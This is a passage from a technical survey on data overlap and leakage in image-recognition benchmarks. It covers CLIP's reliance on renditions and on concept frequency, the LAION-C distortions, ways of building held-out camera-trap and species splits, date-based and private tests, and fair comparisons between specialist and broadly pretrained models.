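Without renditions in training, the model lost 21.8 points on renditions, more than half its accuracy, and did slightly better on photographs. The loss was proportionally similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The third row is a better control than random LAION images, which also differ from LAION-Natural in that many are collages, text or borderline cases. The main change in that row was replacing photographs with renditions, and accuracy on renditions recovered.

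The classifier that selected images for LAION-Natural had a precision of 95% on held-out LAION images, so about one image in twenty in the dataset may be ambiguous or a rendition. Any remaining renditions would have helped the model on the rendition tests, so the true accuracy loss from never seeing a rendition is probably somewhat higher than 21.8 points.

### How the two results fit together

The 2023 and 2024 measurements are consistent because the two experiments removed different sets of images, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the new classifiers on the images left after the earlier experiment had pruned against all six tests. At least 6.4% of them, more than 11 million, were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before the pruning. By these counts, the pruning had removed only about a quarter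 of the clearly identifiable renditions.

A CLIP model can therefore name a drawing without having seen a close match if it has trained on many other drawings, but it does much worse if it has trained on almost none. The 2024 result overturns the interpretation of the 2023 experiment as evidence that CLIP generalises well from photographs to drawings.

It remained unclear which drawings a model needs. If it has seen photographs of dogs and drawings of cats, can it recognise a drawing of a dog? Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with small CLIP models trained on captioned photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet, a benchmark that shows the same classes in several styles. All the models faced the same sketches:

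| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles, such as paintings and clip art, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of some other classes in the answer list | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside the answer list | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Accuracy rises by 24.8 points from the first row to the last. The fourth model gained 17.4 of those points, about 70%, without having seen a sketch of any tested class. This fits the 2023 experiment, where drawings of other things remained in the data. The other styles alone added 10.6 points, so some ability carries over from paintings and clip art to sketches.

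In the third row, surprisingly, adding some sketches made the model slightly worse at recognising others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut. If all its training sketches show certain classes, it tends to answer with one of those classes for any sketch. Training on sketches of classes outside the answer list avoids this, because the model can't give those classes as answers. The sketches in the fourth row came from a different source, so the comparison isn't exact.

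Training on other styles didn't produce good results on Quickdraw, a dataset of very rough doodles, even when the training mixture was diverse. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed these doodles largely separately from the other styles, with few shared internal features.

For bird photographs, the equivalent of a style might be camera-trap images or museum specimens. A model trained without camera-trap images of indigo buntings may still recognize them better if its training data includes camera-trap images of other birds. Removing only the tested species' camera-trap images would therefore measure a different effect from removing all camera-trap images.

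### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used unlearning in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* because they considered retraining CLIP without particular styles computationally prohibitive. They continued training a finished CLIP model until its embeddings of DomainNet pictures were hard to tell from embeddings of random noise. At the same time, they trained it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities.

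After unlearning, accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that received only the ordinary training. But unlearning also lowered accuracy on DomainNet's real photographs from 80.7% to 73.3%, and average accuracy on 33 other datasets from 49.7% to 45.5%. The method damaged the model more widely than intended, so the scores don't show how CLIP would have performed if it had never been trained on those styles. The unlearned model is more useful for what Son and colleagues intended, which was to test fine-tuning methods on a model that is worse at recognizing images in a particular style.

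*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) leaves the model unchanged and divides the test images by how well the pretrained model already matches them to their labels. This is another subset comparison, and the way the groups are formed makes them differ in difficulty.

### Counting how often a concept appears

A model may also do well on a class because its training data contained a great many examples of it, whether or not any resembled the test images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined this for 4,029 concepts, which were class names and nouns from 27 tests. They counted each concept in a pretraining collection as follows:

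1. They reduced the words in every caption to dictionary form and found the captions that contained all the words of the concept.
2. They ran an image-tagging model, RAM++, over the pictures and kept those in which it gave the concept a probability above 0.7. Short written descriptions of each concept helped it with synonyms.
3. They counted the image-text pairs that passed both checks.

Checking both the caption and the image matters because they often don't match. In YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr images, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs, compared with 5% in LAION-400M.

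Across CLIP models trained on four collections, accuracy on a concept $c$ rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its count $f(c)$:

$$A(c)\approx a+b\log_{10} f(c)$$

Each further gain of $b$ points therefore takes ten times as many examples. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy in percent for three of the models. None of them trained on the tests' own training splits for the task, but most had seen the classes:

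| Matching pairs found | ResNet-50 trained on CC3M | ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 47.4 | 60.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 13.9 | 46.4 | 58.9 |
| 10 to 100 | 20.2 | 50.5 | 62.4 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 32.9 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 44.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 |

From the third row to the last, a tenfold increase in examples is associated with an accuracy gain of about 12 points for the CC3M model and 7 for each LAION model.

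The top row shows that it is hard to establish that a concept is absent. The CC3M model scored 5.1% on concepts with no matching pairs, well below its score on rare ones. Both LAION models did as well on concepts with no matches as on those with 1 to 10. The most likely explanation is that the count missed many examples. Udandarao and colleagues had set the tagger to avoid false matches, which made it overlook real ones, and they left zero counts out of their main plots because of this noise. Their count for the red-necked grebe, a widespread water bird, was zero in a collection of 400 million web images, which is implausible. Some of the accuracy could also come from related classes or informative names. A zero in such a count should therefore be recorded as "none found".

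### Whether frequency is the cause

Common concepts also tend to have more close matches in the training data, so similarity could produce the same trend. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained after the deletion of the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test data. Accuracy fell sharply, but it still rose with concept frequency. However, according to their appendix, the pruning used only ImageNet's validation images as the reference, while the trend was measured over 17 classification tests. Images similar to those in other tests, such as CUB, could therefore have stayed in the data. The trend also held for a model trained on 30 million generated images with generated captions, a dataset with a very different mix of concepts.

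The link between frequency and accuracy may still reflect other differences between classes. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Many of its classes are bird species and aircraft types, such as the Kentucky warbler and the A310, which are easy to confuse with similar birds or aircraft however many examples a model has seen. The drop was also smaller for more capable models. A direct test would be to train several models that differ only in the number of Kentucky warbler examples in their data.

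Other work suggests that the link between concept frequency and accuracy varies with the training method and the amount of data. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that uneven class frequencies hurt CLIP less than they hurt networks trained on labels, and that the harm shrank as the data grew, though it didn't disappear.

Two studies from 2025 asked whether accuracy depends only on how often a model saw each object in training, or also on whether it saw the objects together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected photographs from Flickr30k and COCO whose objects never all appeared together in a model's training data, as far as they could determine from their counts. When searching for a photograph from its caption, CLIP models did about as well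 on these new combinations as on familiar ones. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success. A very rare object lowers this mean sharply, so it can make the search fail even when the other objects in the photograph are common.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations do matter. For two words $c_1$ and $c_2$ in LAION-400M's captions, they used pointwise mutual information,

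$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

which is high when the words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. They generated 200,000 pictures, each pairing an ImageNet class with another object. A LAION-trained CLIP model was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pictures with the least usual pairs than on the 5% with the most usual.

Generated pictures of strange pairs might be badly drawn, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap between usual and unusual additions was still 10 points. The experiment changed the test images and kept the training data the same. It shows that the pasted object affects the answer, but some objects may be more distracting for reasons unrelated to how often they appear with the class.

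The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right photograph came in the top ten, which a model can often achieve by recognising each object separately. Qu and Xie required the model to rank the correct class first when the image also contained a distracting object. Wiedemer and colleagues could also count a photograph with three objects as a new combination even if every pair of those objects had appeared together in the pretraining data.

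### LAION-C, a test built to lie outside web data

Instead of removing material from training, benchmark builders can make test images that the web is unlikely to contain. The older ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, fog and compression to ImageNet photographs. These were new to networks trained on clean photographs, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar pictures in LAION by searching for the names of the effects. They replaced them with six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

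- a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours
- shifted, discoloured strips like those of a damaged video
- bent vertical lines
- overlapping geometric shapes
- patches of other images stuck on like stickers
- a checkerboard of bright and dark squares

The test has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair.

Li and colleagues support the claim that LAION-C's distortions are novel with two measurements. Web-trained models find LAION-C much harder than ImageNet-C, and the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of embeddings, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Neither measurement is conclusive, because a familiar distortion can still be hard if it hides the object, and the distance depends on which images a CLIP encoder gives similar embeddings. The distortions are rarer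 on the web than blur but not necessarily absent, since photo mosaics and glitch art exist there.

A large CLIP-based model scored 24.6% on the sticker images and 45.2% on the mosaics, but training on distorted ImageNet images raised these scores to 67.4% and 80.6%, so the images remain solvable. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, strips and lines, and did far better than that person on the other three distortions. Web-trained models can therefore handle some effects that were probably rare or absent in their training data, though the results on drawings alone might suggest otherwise.

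Only the distortions in LAION-C are meant to be new. The underlying pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, and Ramos and colleagues found matches in LAION-400M for about 5% of that set. The classes are everyday ones. LAION-C has also been public since 2025, so a search of any later model's training data should include its images.

### What a reader can say about a given score

Suppose a LAION-trained CLIP model scores 50% on ImageNet-Sketch. Based on the 2023 experiment, close matches probably account for only a few of those points, at least for a similar model and a collection with few repeats. That experiment doesn't show that drawings are an unfamiliar style for the model, and the 2024 experiment suggests that much of the score depends on having trained on renditions.

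Both statements are inferences by analogy when applied to OpenAI's CLIP, which scored 42.3% on the same test. Its web data very probably contained many drawings too.

Frequency counts can help predict a model's accuracy on groups of classes. If a collection has ten examples of one set of species and 10,000 of another, the model will probably do worse on the first set, though we can't tell from the counts how much of the gap is due to frequency. Counts are much less useful for predicting accuracy on a single species, and a count of zero isn't enough to conclude that the model never saw that species.

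A high LAION-C score is evidence that a model can recognise everyday objects under strange distortions, but not that it can identify an unfamiliar bird.

None of these experiments removed images similar to CUB's photographs, so they don't measure how much such images raise a CUB score. An experimenter could measure this with the same pruning method by replacing ImageNet with a documented set of bird photographs that contains no CUB test images. Each test photograph's limit would be its similarity to the closest picture in that set. The experimenter would delete every LAION image whose similarity to a test photograph exceeds that photograph's limit, retrain, and compare the result with a model trained on LAION after removing the same number of random bird pictures. If the control removed random pictures of any kind, the comparison would mix the effect of similarity with the effect of having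 fewer birds.

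## Building a test split the model has not seen

A test split can be new to a model in several ways, and the right choice depends on what people will conclude from the score. A warden who wants to use a model at a new reserve needs test photographs from places that were not in the training data, but the species can all be familiar. Someone who wants to know how a model handles an unknown beetle needs test photographs of species that were not in the training data, and the place matters less.

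| What the score should show | How to build the split | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of known species | Keep all pictures of one observation together, and exclude observations found in the pretraining data | A few images | A copy posted elsewhere goes unnoticed |
| New species | Remove every picture of the test species from the training data, under all their names | Retraining | The model recognises the genus and guesses the rest |
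| New genera | Remove every species in the test genera | Retraining on much less data | The starting weights already cover them |
| New sites or cameras | Put each site wholly in training or wholly in the test | Species found at only one site | Sites also differ in species and image quality |
| New dates | Test on pictures taken after the latest date in the pretraining data | The test goes out of date | The same places and animals recur |
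| New sources | Test on a collection that other people made with other equipment | Matching two sets of labels | Several things change at once |

These steps apply to everything on the lineage record, not only the benchmark's own training images. If the model is already finished, testers can't change its training data, so they have to find test material that could not have been in it.

### Removing overlap from the training data or from the test

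Removing examples that appear in both sets from the training data leaves the test set unchanged but requires retraining the model. Removing them from the test set is quick but can change its mix of species and its difficulty.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* shows both side effects. It fine-tuned a classifier for British wildlife and tested it on 21,640 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. Of these, 1,039 were exact copies of images in the study's own archive, mostly in the training split. The study removed every sequence that contained a copy, because the other frames in such a sequence are near copies, which left 20,212 images.

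Pheasants appeared in 611 of the copies. The final test had 513 pheasant images, so the original had at least 1,124. Their share of the test fell from at least 5.2% to 2.5%, and that alone would lower the score of a model that was unusually good at pheasants. Weighting each species by its original share would correct for this, but not for a change in how hard the remaining pheasant images are.

A stricter subset kept only the 26 contributors with no copied images. It had 1,850 images and no muntjac or red squirrels, and the ranking changed. The next table gives accuracy in percent, counting a general label such as "squirrel" as correct for either squirrel species:

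| Model | Main test | Stricter subset |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 (European) | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

The UK models did better relative to the other models on the stricter subset, whereas they should have done worse if familiar sites had inflated their scores. The new ranking therefore probably reflects chance or the choice of remaining images. None of the differences on the subset was statistically significant.

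Removing the copies from the training data would have meant losing only 954 of 36,657 images and retraining the classifier, which took 48 minutes to train. But the check found only exact copies, so other pictures from the same cameras could still have remained in the training data.

### New images of known species

*BioVITA* (2026) filters its test photographs to exclude those in TreeOfLife-200M, BioCLIP 2's biological training data. TreeOfLife-200M records each image's web address, which for iNaturalist pictures leads to an observation number. *BioVITA* downloaded iNaturalist photographs of the test species and dropped any whose observation number was already in TreeOfLife-200M, leaving 128,645 images of 9,487 species.

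Matching observations is safer than matching individual photographs, because one observation often includes several views of the same animal. It still misses a picture that the photographer also posted on Flickr, or a second observation of the same plant made a day later. BioCLIP 2 starts from weights trained on LAION-2B, so those images would need a separate search.

*Overview of PlantCLEF 2021* (2025) describes a rule for neighbouring plants. If a collector had photographed a species several times, the organisers put all of that collector's observations of it in either training or test. *WoodBR-Cross* (2026), a benchmark for identifying wood, offers two versions of one task with the same 20 species and images. They differ only in whether photographs of one tree may appear in both training and test, so comparing scores on the two would show how much a model gains from having seen the same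 tree.

### New species and new genera

Benchmark builders usually choose new species whose relatives are in the training data. *AnimalCLAP* (2026), which identifies animals from sound, tests on 300 species that are missing from its training data but whose genera and families are present. Only species with fewer than 15 recordings were eligible. This leaves more data for training, but the test then covers only rarely recorded animals.

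The number of test species in each genus also matters. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Object Detection* (2025) holds out 294 bird species, each from a different genus, and at least 293 of those genera have other species in the training data. If the answer list contains only the held-out species, recognising the genus is enough to name nearly all of them, compared with about 79% on the Rare Species test. Builders can prevent this by choosing two or more test species per genus, or by adding the training species to the answer list.

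To test a model on new genera, the builders have to remove every species in those genera from the training data, so the model can rely only on resemblances within the family or on a written description. This suits a claim about very unfamiliar animals, but it can greatly reduce the training data.

Leaving species out of training can lower accuracy even when the task isn't to name them. *Automated detection of wild and cultivated plants in citizen science records* (2026) trained classifiers to judge whether a photographed plant was wild or cultivated. The best accuracy was 87.9% on new records of species included in training and 84.5% on species left out. Some of that drop may come from having less training data, since leaving out one species removed up to a quarter of the records.

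### Bursts and backgrounds in camera-trap images

A random split is unsafe for camera-trap images because it can put photos from the same burst in both the training and test sets. A model may also learn to rely on the background, for example by associating a particular fallen tree with badgers.

The remedy for bursts is to group related images and assign each group whole. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-centre hardware, measures how well a split does this with a leakage rate:

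$$L=\frac{\text{test images with a group mate in training}}{\text{all test images}}$$

For that benchmark, $L$ is 0.75 under a random split and 0 under a grouped one. Any grouped split gives $L = 0$ by construction, however poor the groups are, so a useful check has to test for relationships that the grouping rule didn't use.

The UK study grouped its archive of 48,364 images in three steps:

1. It read capture details from the filenames. Two images belonged together if they shared a sequence code, came from the same block of ten frames on one memory card, or came from the same camera within the same ten-minute period. Only 38% of the images had usable details.
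2. It linked other lookalikes by their hashes and embeddings.
3. It treated every chain of linked images as one group, which gave 27,357 groups, of which 24,321 held a single image.

Fixed blocks of time can separate frames taken seconds apart. Frames from 10:09:58 and 10:10:02 fall into different ten-minute periods, and only the similarity step can put them back in the same group. The study also filled its validation and test splits with the smallest groups first, leaving the largest for training. This met the quotas, but the test split may have fewer long visits by one animal than ordinary camera-trap footage does.

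A later check found no close lookalikes between the held-out and training images, but it used almost the same thresholds as the grouping, so it mainly confirms that the grouping program worked. Of the held-out images, 16–18% had the same camera framing as a training image but showed a different animal or were taken at a different time. The split therefore tests the model on new images, some of them from sites that also appear in the training data.

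On that split, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.991. F1 combines the share of a species' images that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species, and macro-F1 is the average over species. On the MammalWeb images, macro-F1 for exact species names was 0.778. New sites explain only part of the difference. The MammalWeb test also included errors by the program that finds the animals, and the classifier scored zero on muntjac and red squirrels, which had three images each. The average F1 for the other 12 species was about 0.91.

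#### Holding out whole regions

Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SATOYAMACT*, built a stricter test from 12,642 cropped images of animals in three Japanese regions. They grouped frames from the same site taken at most 120 seconds apart, and kept each video clip whole. A deer that triggers the camera again after three minutes would start a new group, but this doesn't affect their main test, in which they trained on two regions and tested on the third, repeating this for each region.

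A simple classifier on BioCLIP's embeddings, trained to recognise five common species, scored 83.9% in Mie, 81.6% in Shizuoka and 59.3% in Wakayama. The Mie images were photographs and those from the other two regions were video, so a drop from Mie to another region could have come from the change in image type. Inoshita and colleagues therefore repeated the test with video alone. The scores were 53.1% in Wakayama and 83.6% in Shizuoka, so the change from photographs to video can't explain Wakayama's low score.

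They also held out one camera position at a time within Wakayama. Among the positions with more images, accuracy ranged from 66.1% at one high in a broadleaf wood to 47.2% at one in a field. The two people who labelled a sample of the video images also agreed least on those from the field. Unclear pictures or uncertain labels may therefore explain some of the apparent difficulty of a new site, and a model trained on images from that field might have struggled too.

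A test with few sites can give a misleading average. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* tested BioCLIP 2 zero-shot at 546 cameras, giving it a list of the species expected at each camera but no training images from any of them. The model scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162, so a benchmark with five of these cameras could make it look excellent or mediocre, depending on which five were chosen.

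Error margins should therefore reflect the number of sites. In the UK study, DeepFaune v1.5.0 led DeepFaune-UK v1.2 by 2.6 points on the main test. Resampling whole sequences gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points, but resampling whole contributors, a rough substitute for sites, gave −0.2 to 4.6. The lead is clear for more images from the same contributors, but less certain for images from new contributors.

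A leak can also favour one system over another. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) compared cameras for driving across fields. Near-infrared images appeared to beat colour at the edges of paddies even when the researchers kept each driving sequence entirely in either the training or the test data. The lead disappeared when they did the same with each site, because the leak had helped near-infrared more than colour.

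When a test split has to separate individual animals as well as cameras, builders can apply several rules in order. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) reserved four named chimpanzees for the test, then two camera locations, and then divided the remaining footage by whole videos. One of the four, Tasha, appears both with and without symptoms, so a model can't classify all her footage correctly just by recognising her.

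#### Testing on another source

A new source is harder still, because it changes the equipment, the photographers and often the species mix at once. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested BioCLIP and four small general-purpose models on 96 species. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.6 points lower on camera-trap images than on iNaturalist photographs. The paper attributes the gap to camera-trap images being harder to read. Overlap may also contribute, since BioCLIP trained on many iNaturalist photographs. Repeating the test with iNaturalist photographs taken after BioCLIP's training would help separate the two causes.

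Good results on held-out sites don't guarantee equally good results on a new source. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026), who also wrote the UK study, split African camera-trap images by site and reached a validation macro-F1 of 0.995. On 31,131 images from three countries that had supplied no training data, accuracy was 90.1%. These are different metrics, and the second also counts animals the system failed to find, so the gap between them doesn't directly show how much moving to new countries reduced performance.

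### Splitting by similarity when dates are missing

Many collections have no timestamps, so builders can't tell which pictures came from one encounter. Adam, Čermák and colleagues, in *WildlifeReID-10k*, faced this problem when they combined 37 datasets for recognising individual animals, such as a particular turtle or leopard. For nine datasets with usable dates, they put roughly the oldest 85% of each animal's observations in training and the rest in the test. For the other 28, they estimated the encounters:

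1. They computed a DINOv2 embedding for every image.
2. For each animal, they linked any two images whose similarity exceeded a threshold chosen by eye for that dataset.
3. They treated each chain of linked images as one encounter and put all such clusters in training.
4. They divided the unlinked images at random between training and test.

In a check of the clustering on 45,637 images with known dates, a single threshold of 0.97 identified 5,601 images as repeats, 685 of which came from a different date than most of their cluster. Choosing thresholds by hand raised the number of identified repeats to 8,206 and cut the errors to 464. These counts measure how often the method grouped images wrongly, but not how often it failed to group pairs from the same encounter, which are the pairs that leak between the training and test sets.

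Adam and colleagues then tested MiewID, an existing model that identifies an animal by finding the most similar training image. The figures are percentages, averaged over individual animals and then over datasets:

| Datasets | Random split | Controlled split |
|---|---|---|
| With dates, split by date | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Without dates, split by similarity | 80.8 | 79.3 |

Splitting by date lowered the score by 12.3 points, while splitting by similarity lowered it by only 1.5. The undated datasets may have had less leakage, or the clustering may have missed many pictures from the same encounter. Animals also grow and acquire scars, which makes a date split harder even without leakage. Applying the similarity method to the nine dated datasets and comparing the scores would show how well it replaces real dates.

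Neither split makes these images new to MiewID, because its training data overlapped with the benchmark. Adam and colleagues excluded another model, MegaDescriptor-L, for that reason, but kept MiewID to see how their splits worked despite the overlap. The splits control which reference pictures MiewID can search at test time, not what it learned in training.

### Tests made after a model's cutoff

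A photograph taken after a model's developers stopped collecting data can't have been in its pretraining collection, so splitting by date is attractive for closed models. Testers should use the latest cutoff on the lineage record, which may belong to a later round of training. They should also use the date the picture was taken rather than the upload date, because a 2019 photograph that reaches iNaturalist in 2026 may have been on Flickr for years.

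The clearest measurement of what a cutoff can change comes from forecasting. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, built a benchmark called TimesX and asked models to predict how often people would search Google for 120 topics. Two were language models with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. The other two were models trained on numerical series, whose documented data excluded the test series in both periods. The errors are relative to a simple baseline forecast, and lower is better:

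| Model | Error before June 2024 | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (language) | 0.514 | 0.594 | +16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language) | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (time series) | 0.563 | 0.573 | +2% |
| Moirai-2.0 (time series) | 0.691 | 0.696 | +1% |

(The changes follow from the rounded errors. The paper gives 14.8% for Gemini.)

The time-series models' steady errors suggest that the later period was not much harder to predict. Without that comparison, unusual events could have explained the rise in the language models' errors. The ranking also changed, with Gemini beating TimesFM before the June 2024 cutoff and losing to it afterwards. Some of the language models' decline may come from outdated background knowledge rather than the loss of memorised answers, but either way their earlier scores overstated how well they would forecast the future.

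Species data also accumulate over time. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) divides photographs from the Atlas of Danish Fungi by year, with training data up to 2021, validation data from 2022 and test data from 2023. It puts species that first appeared in the later years into a separate test as "unknown". The mix of species also changes from year to year, so a lower score in a later year may reflect different species as well as new photographs. In a smaller version of the dataset, the training data covered 215 species and the 2023 test only 193.

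#### New only in part

Using test photographs taken after the pretraining data was collected rules out exact copies but leaves most other kinds of overlap in place. For example, a new photograph of a robin on a much-photographed feeder shows a species, a feeder and perhaps even a bird that already appear in the pretraining data.

*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured the effect of the split on a different task, separating an image into surface colour and shading. Quality was 17.65 decibels with a random split of video frames, 17.28 when the model trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 on new scenes. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the random split's advantage over new scenes, because the characters, materials and lighting stayed the same within each scene.

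Builders can combine a date rule with another rule, but this means using less data. *MoveBench* (2026), which covers animal movements, tests only on later records from individuals absent from training, so those individuals' earlier records go unused.

#### Why these tests expire

Once a test set is public, developers may include it in the training data for later models. FungiTastic's 2023 photographs were recent when the dataset came out in 2024, but they could be in any training set collected since then. Papers that report scores on a date-based split should therefore give both the model's training data cutoff and the dates of the test images.

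Some benchmarks replace their material regularly. Liu and colleagues put the cost of updating TimesX at about $0.70 per variable for each three-month period, or about $133 for all 190 variables. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a set of questions about images, costs about $30 and takes one to two hours to refresh. Its software searches for new pictures that match the visual patterns of the old benchmark. This keeps the versions comparable, but it also means that the new images are in a familiar style.

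### Private tests

Keeping a test set private can keep it useful for longer, but dataset builders use "private" to mean several things. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) had 92,280 private test images, all from the public iNaturalist website. Anyone who downloaded the site's data could have obtained both the photographs and their species names without knowing which ones were in the test.

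Competitions often keep only the answers secret. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) reports that the 2026 PlantCLEF contest reused the 2,105 test photographs from 2025. The public leaderboard uses about 11% of the test data, and the official ranking uses the rest. This split makes it harder for teams to tune their systems to the final score, but it does not prevent earlier exposure to the photographs.

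Photographs that have never been online give better protection, but only until someone tests a commercial model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that sending test items through a company's API reveals them to the company in plain text. A contract can forbid the company from keeping them, but the tester has to trust the company to comply. The paper proposes sending the model and the test, both encrypted, to a sealed part of a processor so that neither side sees the other's material, which requires the company's cooperation.

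Private tests are also difficult for outsiders to check. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, publishes example questions that are not in its live test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes another compromise, in which the builders publish half the test and keep the other half private. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. The comparison works only if the halves are equally hard, and it would miss a leak that exposed both halves.

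### Newly described species

A species name published after a model was trained can't be in that model's training data. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) uses this to build a test from 2,418 articles about species described since 2025. The test excludes fossils, species that look identical to others, and articles without natural photographs, which leaves 285 animals and 12 fungi.

People may have posted photos of a newly named animal species for years under its genus or the name of a close relative, so a model may have already seen it in pretraining. The new name is also of little use in a CLIP-style zero-shot test unless the model knows the genus. *What Makes a Gavagai?* instead gives the model one picture of the species and asks whether other pictures show the same species.

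The source of a picture can reveal the answer. The pictures of new species came from scientific articles, while many of the pictures of other species came from iNaturalist, so a model might accept anything that looked like a museum specimen. The builders blacked out the backgrounds and added pictures of other newly described species from articles as wrong answers. Models accepted these no more often than the iNaturalist pictures, which suggests they weren't relying on this shortcut. However, the benchmark has only two to four test pictures of each new species, so it provides little evidence about any one of them.

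For *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) photographed insects that may have no scientific name. They compared 100 rarely seen kinds from Central and South America with 100 known species from iNaturalist. They call an insect "novel" if a model has probably seen few or no labelled pictures of it, without claiming that it is new to science. They planned to replace a quarter of the images every three months, starting with the oldest and those that models identified too easily. Dropping the easy images makes the test harder over time, so a fall in scores between versions wouldn't show that earlier models had memorised it.

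Most of the novel insects have no species label, so the test can't show whether a model identifies them correctly. A model scores well mainly by answering "Unknown". Claude 3 Opus, one of the older models tested, correctly answered "Unknown" on 87.8% of the novel images, the joint highest score. It also failed to name a species for any of the known insects, so it could have earned that score by answering "Unknown" every time.

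## Comparing a specialist with a broadly pretrained model

The managers of a nature reserve could sort their camera-trap photographs with a specialist, such as a classifier trained on the reserve's own labelled pictures, or with a generalist such as CLIP. A table with one accuracy figure for each model may not be enough to choose between them, because readers use such tables to answer three questions, and a comparison that is fair for one question can be unfair for another.

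| Question | What must be equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which system works better in use? | The new images, the species it must tell apart, and the time and money available | Training data, model size, names, starting weights |
| Which training method learns more from the same data? | Training data, starting weights, model size, computing time, tuning effort | The method |
| Which model generalises better to unseen material? | What is unseen, the class names and the list of possible answers | Training data and size, if neither model has seen the test material |

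The managers need a test on new photographs from the reserve. If the generalist scores higher because it was trained on far more data, it is still the better tool for them. But the higher score doesn't show that training on captions is a better method than training on species labels. To find that out, a researcher would have to train both kinds of model on the same images, from the same starting weights and with the same computing time.

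Changing only a model's starting weights makes it possible to measure what pretraining adds. *TSFM-Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2024), a benchmark for forecasting models, trained each model twice on the same 5% of a dataset's training data, starting once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. On ETTh2, a set of readings from electricity transformers, Timer had an error of 0.295 with the pretrained weights and 0.382 without them. GPT4TS, which adapts a language model to forecasting, had an error of 0.322 with them and 0.314 without, so pretraining on text didn't help here. Comparing only the two pretrained models couldn't have separated the effect of pretraining from other differences between them.

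Comparing how well two models generalise requires test material that is new to both, so it must also be absent from the data used to train their starting weights. The Rare Species test does not meet this condition for BioCLIP and SigLIP, because its species were withheld from BioCLIP's biological data but not from SigLIP's web data.

### Unfair advantages on both sides

A generalist may have trained on the test photographs, with captions that name the species. The specialist's advantage is easier to overlook because it comes from normal practice. For example, the same team collected and filtered CUB's training and test photographs in the same way, so a classifier trained on the training split is tested on similar photographs. With camera-trap images, the specialist may also have learned the backgrounds at the test cameras. A high score is then good evidence that it works at those cameras,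 but weak evidence that it would work at others.

Forecasting benchmarks openly give specialists an advantage by training them on earlier data from the datasets they are tested on. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) trained specialists on the first 90% of each dataset's time span and tested them on the last 10%. It also tried 15 combinations of settings for each deep-learning specialist on each of 97 tasks. The generalists made their forecasts without training on the benchmark's training split. This is a reasonable comparison for a business that would train a specialist on its own sales records anyway, but it doesn't show which model would do better on an unfamiliar series.

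The list of possible answers can matter as much as the training data. A classifier trained on CUB can only answer with one of CUB's 200 species, so it never mistakes a test bird for a species outside the benchmark. Suppose a broadly pretrained model can choose from every bird name, and for a photograph of a Kentucky warbler it gives 45% probability to one species outside CUB and 30% to Kentucky warbler. Its answer is wrong, but it would be right if the tester limited it to CUB's 200 names.

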